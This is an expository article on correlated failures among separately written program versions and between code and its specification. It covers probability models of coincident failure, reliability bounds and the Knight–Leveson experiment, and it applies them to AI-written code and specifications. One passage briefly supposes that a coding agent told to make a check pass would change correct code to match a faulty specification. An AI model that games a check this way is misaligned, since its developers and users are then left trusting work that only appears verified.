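# Correlated failures in N-version programming and in independently generated specifications

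## What N-version programming is and what a separately written specification is for

N-version programming is a method for building software that keeps working when one of its programs is wrong. Several people or teams each write a complete program, called a version, to the same requirement. The requirement is a statement of what the software should do, usually in ordinary language. The system runs all N versions on every input, and a component called the voter compares the outputs and passes on the one that most versions produced.

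Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe it as the software counterpart of a hardware practice, in which engineers install several copies of a component so that the good copies outvote a broken one. Identical copies of a program would be useless for this, because a program fails due to a fault, a mistake in its text, and every copy has the same text. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) say the natural defence is to add different code, which may not have the same faults. They trace the intuition back to Charles Babbage, who recommended using two computers, which then meant people who did calculations.

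Two versions are enough for some purposes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists systems already in service. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. In a reactor protection system, either of two programs may be able to order a shutdown alone. Such a pair, called a 1-out-of-2 system, fails only when both programs fail on the same input.

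### What voting gains if failures are independent

A given program fails on the same inputs every time, so it may seem odd to speak of its chance of failing. The chance lies in the inputs. Nobody knows which input will come next, and a version's failure rate is the probability that the next one falls in the set that the version gets wrong. Two versions A and B have failure independence if, on a randomly drawn input,

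P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails).

A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs are identical. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) treats failure independence as a much stronger assumption than the hope that separate teams will make different mistakes.

Suppose that three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and that all three fail independently. A two-out-of-three vote goes wrong when at least two versions fail. Write p for the failure rate. Exactly two versions fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three possible pairs, and all three fail with probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001 that comes to 0.000002998, or about 3 failures in a million inputs, where one version alone would fail 1,000 times. A 1-out-of-2 system would fail once in a million, and a majority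 vote among five versions about once in 100 million. (This counts every double failure as a lost vote. If the two failing versions give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority, and a careful design can treat that as an alarm.)

Figures like these led people to expect a great deal from N-version programming. Knight and Leveson report the argument that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and that savings on validation would offset the cost of the extra versions. Under one proposal, developers could even get their versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depends on separately programmed versions failing independently. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli call this the "key assumption" of software fault tolerance.

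Even slight dependence between versions can make the voted result much less reliable. If two of the three versions give the same wrong output on one input in 10,000, the vote goes wrong at least that often. That is 33 times the rate expected if the versions failed independently, even though each version still fails only once in 1,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on 27 student programs and rejected it. One reason it can fail in principle is that some inputs are harder for everybody. Littlewood and colleagues therefore warn against claiming a failure rate of 1 in a million for a pair of versions just because each has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

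### Separate writers and different text are not enough

The word "independent" has caused some of the trouble, and Littlewood and colleagues complain of its "profligate" use. A project manager can control how people work, for example by putting the teams in different cities and forbidding them to talk. This may lead to programs with different text, and programs with different text may fail on different inputs, but neither is guaranteed. Of these differences, only the difference in failures protects the user.

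Suppose a shop's requirement is "discount for customers over 65". Two programmers who have never met may both take this to include customers aged exactly 65. One writes a Python test for whether the age is at least 65. The other writes a Rust function that refuses the discount below 65 and grants it otherwise. Although the code and the languages differ, both programs fail at age 65 and nowhere else. If one customer in 50 is 65, each program fails on 2% of customers. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.04% of customers, but they fail together on 2%, fifty times as often.

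Knight and Leveson expected separately written versions to share mistakes before they ran their experiment. They wrote that people tend to make the same mistakes even when they work separately, such as treating boundary conditions incorrectly. They called the independence in an earlier project "syntactic only" because the same person had written all three specifications for its versions, each in a different language.

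### A specification as a second statement of intent

A specification is a machine-checkable statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes ways to check code against a specification. Developers can run the code on chosen test inputs, evaluate the specification each time the program runs in production, or use a verifier, which tries to prove that the code satisfies the specification on every possible input. A type is a weak specification that limits only the kind of value a program may take or return, such as a number or a piece of text.

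The person who writes a specification can misunderstand the requirement as easily as the programmer can. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore insist, in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, that the real standard is the requirement, not the specification. A verifier cannot check the code against what the customer wanted. It compares two formal texts, the code and the specification, and a pass means that they are consistent with each other.

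That makes the check much like N-version programming. Knight and Leveson report an old argument for writing programs in pairs, which was that nobody would then have to work out the correct outputs for the tests. The developers could run both programs on many cases and treat matching outputs as correct. Anyone who trusts a program because it satisfies its specification is making much the same inference, with the specification in place of the second program.

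Some of the differences between voting and verification favour the specification. A voter compares outputs one input at a time, during operation, whereas a verifier covers all inputs before anyone uses the program, so a disagreement on any input is enough to stop the program. A specification can also describe a result without describing a method. For sorting, it requires only that the output contain the same items as the input, in order, which is rather different from writing a sorting program. In the discount example, though, the rule and the program that applies it are nearly the same line.

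The question has become pressing because AI models now write a great deal of code, faster than people can review it, and the same models can write specifications. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* that generating the specification "only relocates the trust problem". Someone still has to establish that the specification captures what the user meant.

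### The four cases

The code and the specification can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. When both are wrong, it matters a great deal whether they are wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop counts age in whole years and means what it wrote, so the discount starts at 66.

| Code grants the discount to | Specification requires it for | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|
| over 65 (right) | over 65 (right) | Pass. The shop gets what it wanted. |
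| 65 and over (wrong) | over 65 (right) | Fail at age 65. The fault comes to light. |
| over 65 (right) | 65 and over (wrong) | Fail at age 65. The alarm concerns correct code. |
| 65 and over (wrong) | 60 and over (wrong, differently) | Fail at ages 60 to 64. |
| 65 and over (wrong) | 65 and over (wrong, same way) | Pass. Every customer of 65 gets a discount by mistake. |

A wrong specification for correct code is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes a more serious problem if a developer, or a coding agent told to make the check pass, changes the code to match it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* contains a real example.

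In a 2026 paper, a large language model wrote a specification for a function that returns the longest string in a list. The specification compiled, but its conditions contradict each other when the list contains "a" twice, so no program can satisfy them for that list.

When code and its specification contain different errors, they usually disagree somewhere, and someone has to investigate, but the errors may not get fixed. In the fourth row of the table, a developer who notices the disagreement at ages 60 to 64 may simply change the 60 in the specification to 65. The check now passes, and the pair has moved to the last row. Matching errors produce no disagreement, so the result looks the same as when both texts are right.

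The discount function has the type "number to true/false". Both readings of the requirement have that type, so a type check passes both. It would catch a program that returned the word "yes", but few other errors. The shop wants only one of the 2¹²¹ ways to assign true or false to each age from 0 to 120, but the type allows all of them.

### Sound, complete and weak specifications

Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it allows only behaviour the user intends, and complete if it allows all the behaviour the user intends. Lahiri swaps the words, calling a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. For the shop, "a customer gets the discount exactly when over 65" is both sound and complete.

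Half of that rule, "every customer over 65 gets the discount", is complete, since it allows everything the shop wants, but it is not sound, because it doesn't rule out discounts for customers aged 65 or under. The faulty program passes, and so does one that gives everybody the discount. A specification like this, which allows wrong outputs because it constrains too little, is called weak. The other half, "only customers over 65 get the discount", is also weak, since a program that gives nobody the discount would satisfy it. But it rejects the faulty program, because it forbids a discount at 65. How useful a weak specification is depends on whether it constrains the cases the code gets wrong.

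Weak specifications are common and can look strong. Lahiri describes a model-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although the empty list always satisfies it. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, examined 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models, and found that 22.7% placed no condition on the output.

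A specification can also be sound but incomplete. If the correct discount rule also had a clause granting the discount to every 65-year-old customer, it would both forbid and require the discount at that age. No output could satisfy the rule, so every program would fail, much as with the list that contains "a" twice.

The misreading "65 and over" is neither sound nor complete. It allows a discount at 65, which the shop does not intend, and rejects the refusal that the shop does intend. But it gives an answer for every age, as the correct rule does, so a reviewer looking for gaps would find none. The writer may have misread the requirement, or may have described what the faulty code does, producing what Wang and colleagues call a misled specification. Hiding the code from the writer prevents only the second mistake.

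### Which kinds of separation help

Suppose one reader in ten misreads "over 65" as including 65. If the writer of the code and the writer of the specification misread independently, both make the mistake in one pair in 100, and checking the code against the specification catches nine out of ten faulty programs. If they always misread together, both make it in one pair in ten and the check catches none of the faulty programs, though the second text takes just as much work to write.

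A developer using AI models can separate the writing of the specification from the writing of the code in several ways, some of which take almost no effort. The same model can write the specification from a new prompt, or in a new session that doesn't include the code. A second model or a person can write it instead, or the developer can ask for it in a different formal language. Each of these methods leaves something in common. A new session uses a model with the same training, a second model was probably trained on much of the same text, and even a person starts from the same wording of the task.

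Ron and colleagues compare their setup with Knight and Leveson's. Knight and Leveson used students at two universities who were told not to discuss the work, but who shared a requirements document and, very likely, much of a curriculum. Ron and colleagues vary the model, the programming language and the harness, the software that lets a model edit files and run tools. They list the shared document, shared training data and overlapping model lineages as the remaining links between versions.

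Separating the writers cannot help if the requirement itself is wrong. If the shop meant "65 and over" but wrote "over 65", two careful readers would agree on a rule that nobody wanted. Lahiri stresses that only the user can settle whether the requirement is right. He describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs and asks the user about inputs on which they differ. If every candidate treats 65 the same way, the comparison gives no reason to ask about it.

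Researchers therefore need to measure whether a new prompt, a new session, a second model, a different language or a human author makes matching errors rarer, and by how much.

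## What probability theory says about programs failing together

Two programmers can make mistakes independently of each other and still write programs that fail together far more often than they would if the failures were independent. Suppose again that one reader in ten takes the shop's requirement, "discount for customers over 65", to include 65, and that one customer in 50 is that age. A randomly chosen programmer's version then fails, on average, on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.002² of inputs, or 4 in a million. But in one pair in 100, both programmers misread the phrase, and their versions fail together on 2% of customers, so the average across all pairs is 0.0002. This is fifty times the rate for independent failures, because the misreading affects the same customers in both versions.

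Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave this argument its general form.

### Two versions from one process

Eckhardt and Lee model two random draws. The first is an input, drawn as often as it would occur in real use. The second is a program. They treat writing a version as picking a program at random from the population that a development process could produce. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of that population that fails on input x. In the shop example, θ(65) = 0.1, and θ is 0 at every other age.

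Write E for an average over inputs, with common inputs counting for more. The chance that a random version fails on a random input is

P(one version fails) = E[θ].

Now draw two versions separately from the same population, and hold the input fixed at x. Each version fails with probability θ(x). Because the draws are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². This is a generous assumption, since it rules out any contact or imitation between the teams, and Littlewood and colleagues remark that even advocates of diversity might consider it an unattainable ideal. Letting the input vary again gives

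P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of θ, a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction assuming independent failures. The second is never negative and is zero only if θ is the same on every input that can occur. So versions from one process fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard.

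Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Suppose two sets of conditions are equally common, and each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set and 0.6 under the other. Each coin then lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected of independent coins. The probability is higher because both coins are tossed under the same conditions, even though neither affects the other.

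With software the gap is usually much wider, because a decent program handles most inputs correctly and its failures cluster on a few. If 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0, one version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If versions failed independently, a pair would fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001, but under the model the probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. Once the first version has failed, the input must be one of the 1% with θ = 0.1, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

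A two-out-of-three vote fails on a hard input when at least two versions fail, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Over all inputs, the vote fails with probability 0.00028. That is about 3.6 times better than a single version, but the improvement would be 333-fold if the versions failed independently.

The benefit depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. Versions from all four populations in this table fail, on average, on one input in 1,000.

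| Where the difficulty lies | Both versions of a pair fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 on every input | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| θ = 0.5 on 0.2% of inputs | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| θ = 0.8 on 0.125% of inputs | 0.0008 | 0.00112 |

Voting achieves nothing in the third row and does harm in the last, because on an input that most programmers get wrong, the majority is wrong more often than one programmer. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting cannot reduce reliability on average as long as θ never exceeds 0.5. They also show that as the number of versions grows without limit, the vote fails on every input with θ above 0.5 and half the time where θ is exactly 0.5, so those inputs limit how far adding versions can reduce failures. In one of their examples, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added.

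They had no measurements of θ, so they tried a distribution they thought realistic. Under it, a version failed on average on two inputs in 10,000, no version failed on about 99% of inputs, and θ reached 0.1 on only one input in 100,000. Using five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would have fallen more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

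An input can be difficult in this sense without confusing the programmers. Bishop traced a mechanism called error masking in programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. Suppose that a program's output is true if any one of several conditions is true, and that on 99% of inputs at least one of them is. Two versions contain unrelated faults, each of which wrongly makes some condition true on a tenth of inputs, independently of everything else. On the 99%, the output would have been true anyway, so neither fault affects it. On the remaining 1%, the output should be false, so each version fails a tenth of the time. These are the same figures as in the worked example, so the versions fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts. The dependence comes from the logic of the task, so changing the programmers would not remove it.

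### Versions from two different processes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different processes, for example from teams using different programming languages or test methods. Process A has difficulty function θA and process B has θB. On a fixed input x, a version from each fails with probability θA(x)θB(x). The average over inputs is

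P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is the average of (θA − E[θA])(θB − E[θB]). It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs from different processes may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two processes each have θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, and the two sets of difficult inputs don't overlap. Versions from either process fail on average once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a pair with one version from each process would fail together once in a million inputs. The pair never fails together, because no input is difficult for both processes. The covariance is −0.000001, which exactly cancels the product of the two average failure rates.

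To beat independence, however, A's and B's hard inputs must be almost completely separate. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the pair fails together with probability 0.005 × 0.1² = 0.00005, which is still half the probability for two versions from A. The overlap has to fall to one in 100 of A's hard inputs to match independence. Bishop found faults that never overlapped in the two reactor programs, which computed the same yes/no value. One program could be wrong only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so one was always right. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project before examining the finished programs.

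Other things being equal, drawing the two versions from different processes is still a good choice. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] can be no larger than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²], so a mixed pair is at least as reliable as the average of a pair from A and a pair from B. It can be less reliable than the better of those two pairs, for example when B is a bad process. Suppose versions from B fail half the time on 1% of inputs, and 30% of those inputs are also hard for A. A mixed pair then fails together with probability 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00015, compared with 0.0001 for two versions from A.

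These formulas show why the choice of processes usually matters more than the number of versions. When n versions come from one process with θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere, they all fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ, so reaching one in a million takes four versions. Two versions are enough if they come from different processes of this kind that share only one in 100 of their hard inputs. Where θ is 1, extra versions from the same process don't help. A language model that takes "over 65" to include 65 on every run has θ(65) = 1, and a hundred programs from it would all grant the discount at 65. Adding one version from another process with θ(65) = 0.1 would cut joint failures at 65 tenfold. The number of versions matters more when θ is small everywhere, because each extra version then multiplies the joint failure rate by a small factor. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software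 Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) uses both models to study large pools of AI-written programs, varying the AI model, the programming language and the amount of randomness in the output.

For systems that fail only when every version fails, Littlewood and Miller showed that spreading the versions evenly over equally good processes is best. With five versions and three processes, AABBC is better than AAABC. The rule does not carry over to majority voting. In a hypothetical example, three small groups of inputs each make up 0.05% of the total. Versions from process A always fail on groups 1 and 2, versions from B on groups 2 and 3, and versions from C on groups 1 and 3. Every version fails on 0.1% of inputs, and so does a vote among three versions from A. A vote among one version from each process fails on all three groups, or 0.15% of inputs, because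 two of the three versions are wrong on each group. If one correct version were enough, those same three versions would never fail as a system.

The same algebra applies to checking code against a specification. Littlewood and colleagues note that it also describes two methods of finding faults, or two people doing the same task. For a program with a yes/no output, let θA(x) be the chance that the code is wrong on x, and θB(x) the chance that the specification allows the wrong answer there. If the two writers work separately, the probability that the code gives a wrong answer and the specification allows it is again E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB). A verifier does somewhat better than this, because it also rejects the program if the code and specification disagree on any other input.

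The formula separates two reasons the check can miss a fault. A weak specification makes E[θB] large, whoever wrote the code, and a shared misreading makes the covariance large. Using a different writer for the specification may reduce the covariance, but does not by itself strengthen a weak specification.

### When one component may be perfect

In general, nobody can calculate a pair's joint failure rate from the two separate failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a useful exception. It arose from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that this claim might be credible.

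Call the complex component A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let pB be the probability that B is not perfect. The system fails only if both components fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. To be on the safe side, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

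P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it was not for two ordinary versions. When A fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes an ordinary B more likely to fail too. But whether B is perfect does not depend on the input, so a hard input does not change the chance that B is imperfect. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is one chance in 100 that B is imperfect, the system's failure probability is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

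The proof treats pA and pB as known. It also requires that either component can make the system safe without the other, and that they share little machinery. In practice assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirement, which should make them trust B less too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that a cause of failure common to both components exists, and assume that the system is certain to fail if it does. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With C = 0.00001 and the figures above, that is about 0.00002. If engineers reduced both pA and pB to 0.0001, their product would drop to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 0.00001 because of C.

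They also report a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that avoids assuming independent beliefs. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that pB is, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

A short specification could replace B if the system checks each output against it during operation. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this arrangement as a monitor, a simple component that raises an alarm when a complex one breaks a safety property. The rate of missed failures is then at most A's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared parts such as sensors. To be of much use, the arrangement needs a sound specification, meaning one that rejects every wrong output, and a safe response to alarms. The specification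 should also be much simpler than the code, which is true of the one for sorting but not of the discount rule.

Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) describes the probability of imperfection, pB, as a link between the correctness that formal verification aims for and the reliability figures that engineers need for whole systems. A proof alone does not make pB zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed components, but admit that nobody has much experience of estimating pB. For an AI-written specification drawn at random from the collection that Misu and colleagues examined, pB is at least 0.227, well above that range, because 22.7% of the specifications placed no condition on the output.

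The bound fails if the programmer and the specification writer misread the requirement in the same way, even if pB looks small. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that both take "over 65" to include 65. In that case, the program gives the wrong answer to 2% of customers, and the specification allows it every time. This adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the average failure rate, twenty times the 0.00001 that came from multiplying pA and pB. More testing will not help if the testers base their expected answers on the same misreading, and neither will a more careful proof.

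An accident in 1997 shows the opposite error, a specification that rejects correct behaviour. On American Airlines Flight 903, designers had set a monitor to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft stalled and rolled faster than that, so the monitor reset the connection, and the main displays went blank for a while as the pilots tried to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as designed and that the fault lay in the property it checked.

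### The limits of testing

If theory cannot justify independence, one might hope to establish it by running the versions and counting coincident failures. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that this is impossible for the failure rates that aircraft and similar systems require, which can be as low as one in a billion per hour. For three versions with majority voting,

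P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail).

The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so no pair can have a joint failure rate above the target for the whole system. If versions failed independently, testers could measure each version's failure rate, which might be fairly high, and multiply these rates to get the joint rates. Otherwise, they have to measure the joint rates directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard. By one calculation, testing 10,000 copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would take about 114 years to reach the first expected failure.

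A long test without any coincident failures can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is once in 10 million. A 100-year test, about 876,000 hours, has about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. An engineer who concluded from it that the versions were independent would put the failure rate of a three-version system at 3 in 10 billion per hour, when it was really about 1 in 10 million. So an experiment on fairly unreliable programs can refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for extremely reliable programs.

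This argument is weaker for small programs that run quickly. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 failure-free trials give 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000, and the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Showing a rate below one in a billion per input with the same confidence therefore takes about 4.6 billion trials, which a computer running a million a second would finish in under 80 minutes. But the test inputs must occur with the same relative frequencies as in real use, and the testers need a trusted source of correct answers, which the other versions cannot provide.

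Butler and Finelli left open the possibility of a formula for system failure that does not include the joint failure rates and whose other terms need only a moderate amount of testing. The bound for a possibly perfect component only partly achieves this, because testers can measure pA, but pB rests on expert judgement about proofs, designs and requirements.

### Estimating difficulty from data

The models show, without any data, that developing versions separately does not by itself make their failures independent, and that adding a version cannot make a system worse if the system needs only one correct version. They do not give the size of any gain, which depends on θ. Because θ is specific to a development process and a requirement, and its average also depends on how often each input occurs, a measurement on one task may not hold for another.

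Measuring θ takes many programs. If one version in 1,000 fails on some input, an experimenter with 27 versions will probably see none of them fail there. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) had a collection of more than 2.5 million programs submitted to a programming website for over 1,500 problems. He could run the submissions for a problem on thousands of inputs and compute the difficulty function directly.

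Even a perfectly known θ describes an average over versions that might have existed, while a user relies on one particular pair. In the shop, the average joint failure rate was 0.0002, but 99 pairs in 100 never fail together and the remaining one fails together on 2% of customers. Eckhardt and Lee stress the same distinction. Two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs without contradicting the model, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased.

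For safety, the spread of failure rates across versions can matter more than the average. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the average failure rate, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the failure rate that an assessor can rule out with 99% confidence falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if the good versions all shared one fault and the bad versions each had extra faults of their own. The second version would then mainly protect against having picked a bad one.

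Testing also affects how often versions fail together, because it alters the versions. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions diverse. If developers debug two versions by comparing their outputs, they remove only the faults that make the versions disagree. Both versions improve, but a larger share of their remaining failures are coincident.

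An experimenter can estimate the average joint failure rate without knowing θ at each input, by running all the versions on the same inputs and counting how often each pair fails together. With 27 versions there are 351 pairs, but they overlap because each version belongs to 26 of them.

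## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, got their 27 versions from students, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine. Earlier projects had found faults common to several versions, but Knight and Leveson argued that none of those projects allowed a statistically valid conclusion about whether versions fail independently. In two of them, the experimenters had counted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so they could have missed any error the versions shared. Knight and Leveson designed every part of their experiment to test independence.

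### The launch interceptor problem

The students wrote part of an imaginary anti-missile system. Their programs received between 2 and 100 points, representing radar reflections, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. To do so, a program had to work out whether each of 15 conditions held somewhere in the list of points. Four of them were:

- two consecutive points lie further apart than a given length;
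- three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius;
- three consecutive points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount;
- three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area.

Eight of the 15 are variants of earlier conditions, for points that have a set number of other points between them.

Each input supplies its own lengths, radii and other limits, along with a 15-by-15 table of rules for combining the conditions. Each entry specifies whether to join a pair of conditions with "and", join them with "or", or ignore them. The program uses these rules to compute a second table of the same size and a list of 15 true/false values, and it launches only if all 15 are true. The second table, the list and the launch decision come to 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 results, each true or false.

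The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in an experiment with three versions. That team had found ambiguities in the requirement. Knight and Leveson rewrote the requirement with those ambiguities in mind, which makes it harder to blame shared failures on its wording.

### Writing and running the versions

The programmers were seniors and graduate students who knew the purpose of the experiment. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other but let them use any reference book, since two separate companies might also use the same book. Students emailed their questions about the requirements, and if a question exposed a general flaw, every student got the answer. They all wrote in Pascal and used a supplied function that compared numbers to six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not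 count as failures.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. After debugging, each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The inputs were different for each program, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them. According to the students' logs, reading, design and debugging took about 48 hours on average. The finished programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines.

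From May to September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson checked the outputs against a reference program from the earlier project, which had already gone through several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. This comparison could not detect an error shared by all 27 versions and the reference program, but finding one would only have added to the coincident failures. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of service, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes.

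Six versions never failed. Another 17 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, and the worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.07%. Most of the programs were more reliable than expected by the students who wrote them, whose estimates ranged from 75% to 100%.

Even so, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
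|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

### The test of independence

Independent versions also fail together now and then, so the 1,255 inputs mean little until one knows how many to expect. Knight and Leveson took each version's observed failure rate as its true rate. Call these rates p₁ to p₂₇. If the versions fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

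P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

For the chance that version 1 alone fails, replace the factor (1 − p₁) by p₁, which gives P₀ × p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding up the same expression for all 27 versions gives the chance that exactly one fails:

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

All remaining cases have two or more failures, so their probability is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure rates, P₀ is 0.981165, P₁ is 0.018708 and the remainder is 0.000127. Multiplying these probabilities by a million gives the expected counts.

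| Versions failing on an input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| Exactly one | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two or more | 127 | 1,255 |

Coincident failures were ten times as common as they would have been if the versions had failed independently. The discrepancy was greater when more versions failed together. Under independence, three or more versions would have failed on the same input about 0.5 times in a million, but they did so 704 times in a million.

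To see whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson computed

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed count of 1,255, n is a million and P is the probability of two or more failures. The numerator is the excess over the expected count. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random fluctuations in the count, and here it is about 11. Their value of z was 100.51, so the excess was about 100 times the size of a typical fluctuation. If the versions failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 only about once in 100 repeats of the experiment. Knight and Leveson had chosen that as their threshold, and so they rejected independence at the 99% level.

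The 99% level describes how strict the test was, not how dependent the failures were. With a million inputs, the test would also have rejected independence at a count of 154, only about a fifth more than expected. The ratio of 1,255 observed to 127 expected, and how often particular pairs failed together, show the amount of dependence.

On average, each of the 351 pairs of versions failed together on 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.36 expected if versions failed independently, but the number varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, 0.3 joint failures would be expected in a million inputs. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected. Only 36 of the 162 pairs with one version from each university ever failed together.

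The published counts also allow an estimate of how much using two universities reduced coincident failures. A pair of versions from the same university failed together on an average of 14.7 inputs per million, and a pair from different universities on 10.9. If failures were independent, the figure would be about 0.36 for both kinds of pair. Pairing programmers from opposite sides of the continent therefore removed at most about a quarter of the coincident failures. Even that difference may be due to chance, because a handful of versions account for most of these failures.

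### Mistakes that several students made

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, and about half of these faults involved two or more programs. Bishop lists eight sets of similar faults, none of which affects more than four of the 27 versions.

Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic for angles between 0 and 180 degrees, but the supplied function compared only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. For example, an angle of 3.14109 radians is slightly less than 180 degrees, which is 3.14159 radians. The two angles differ when rounded to six digits, but both cosines round to −1.00000. If the input requires any departure from a straight line to be counted, a program that compares cosines misses this one. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures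 in each of the four versions, but only eight times did it cause more than one version to fail on the same input. Even a shared misconception, then, need not produce many coincident failures.

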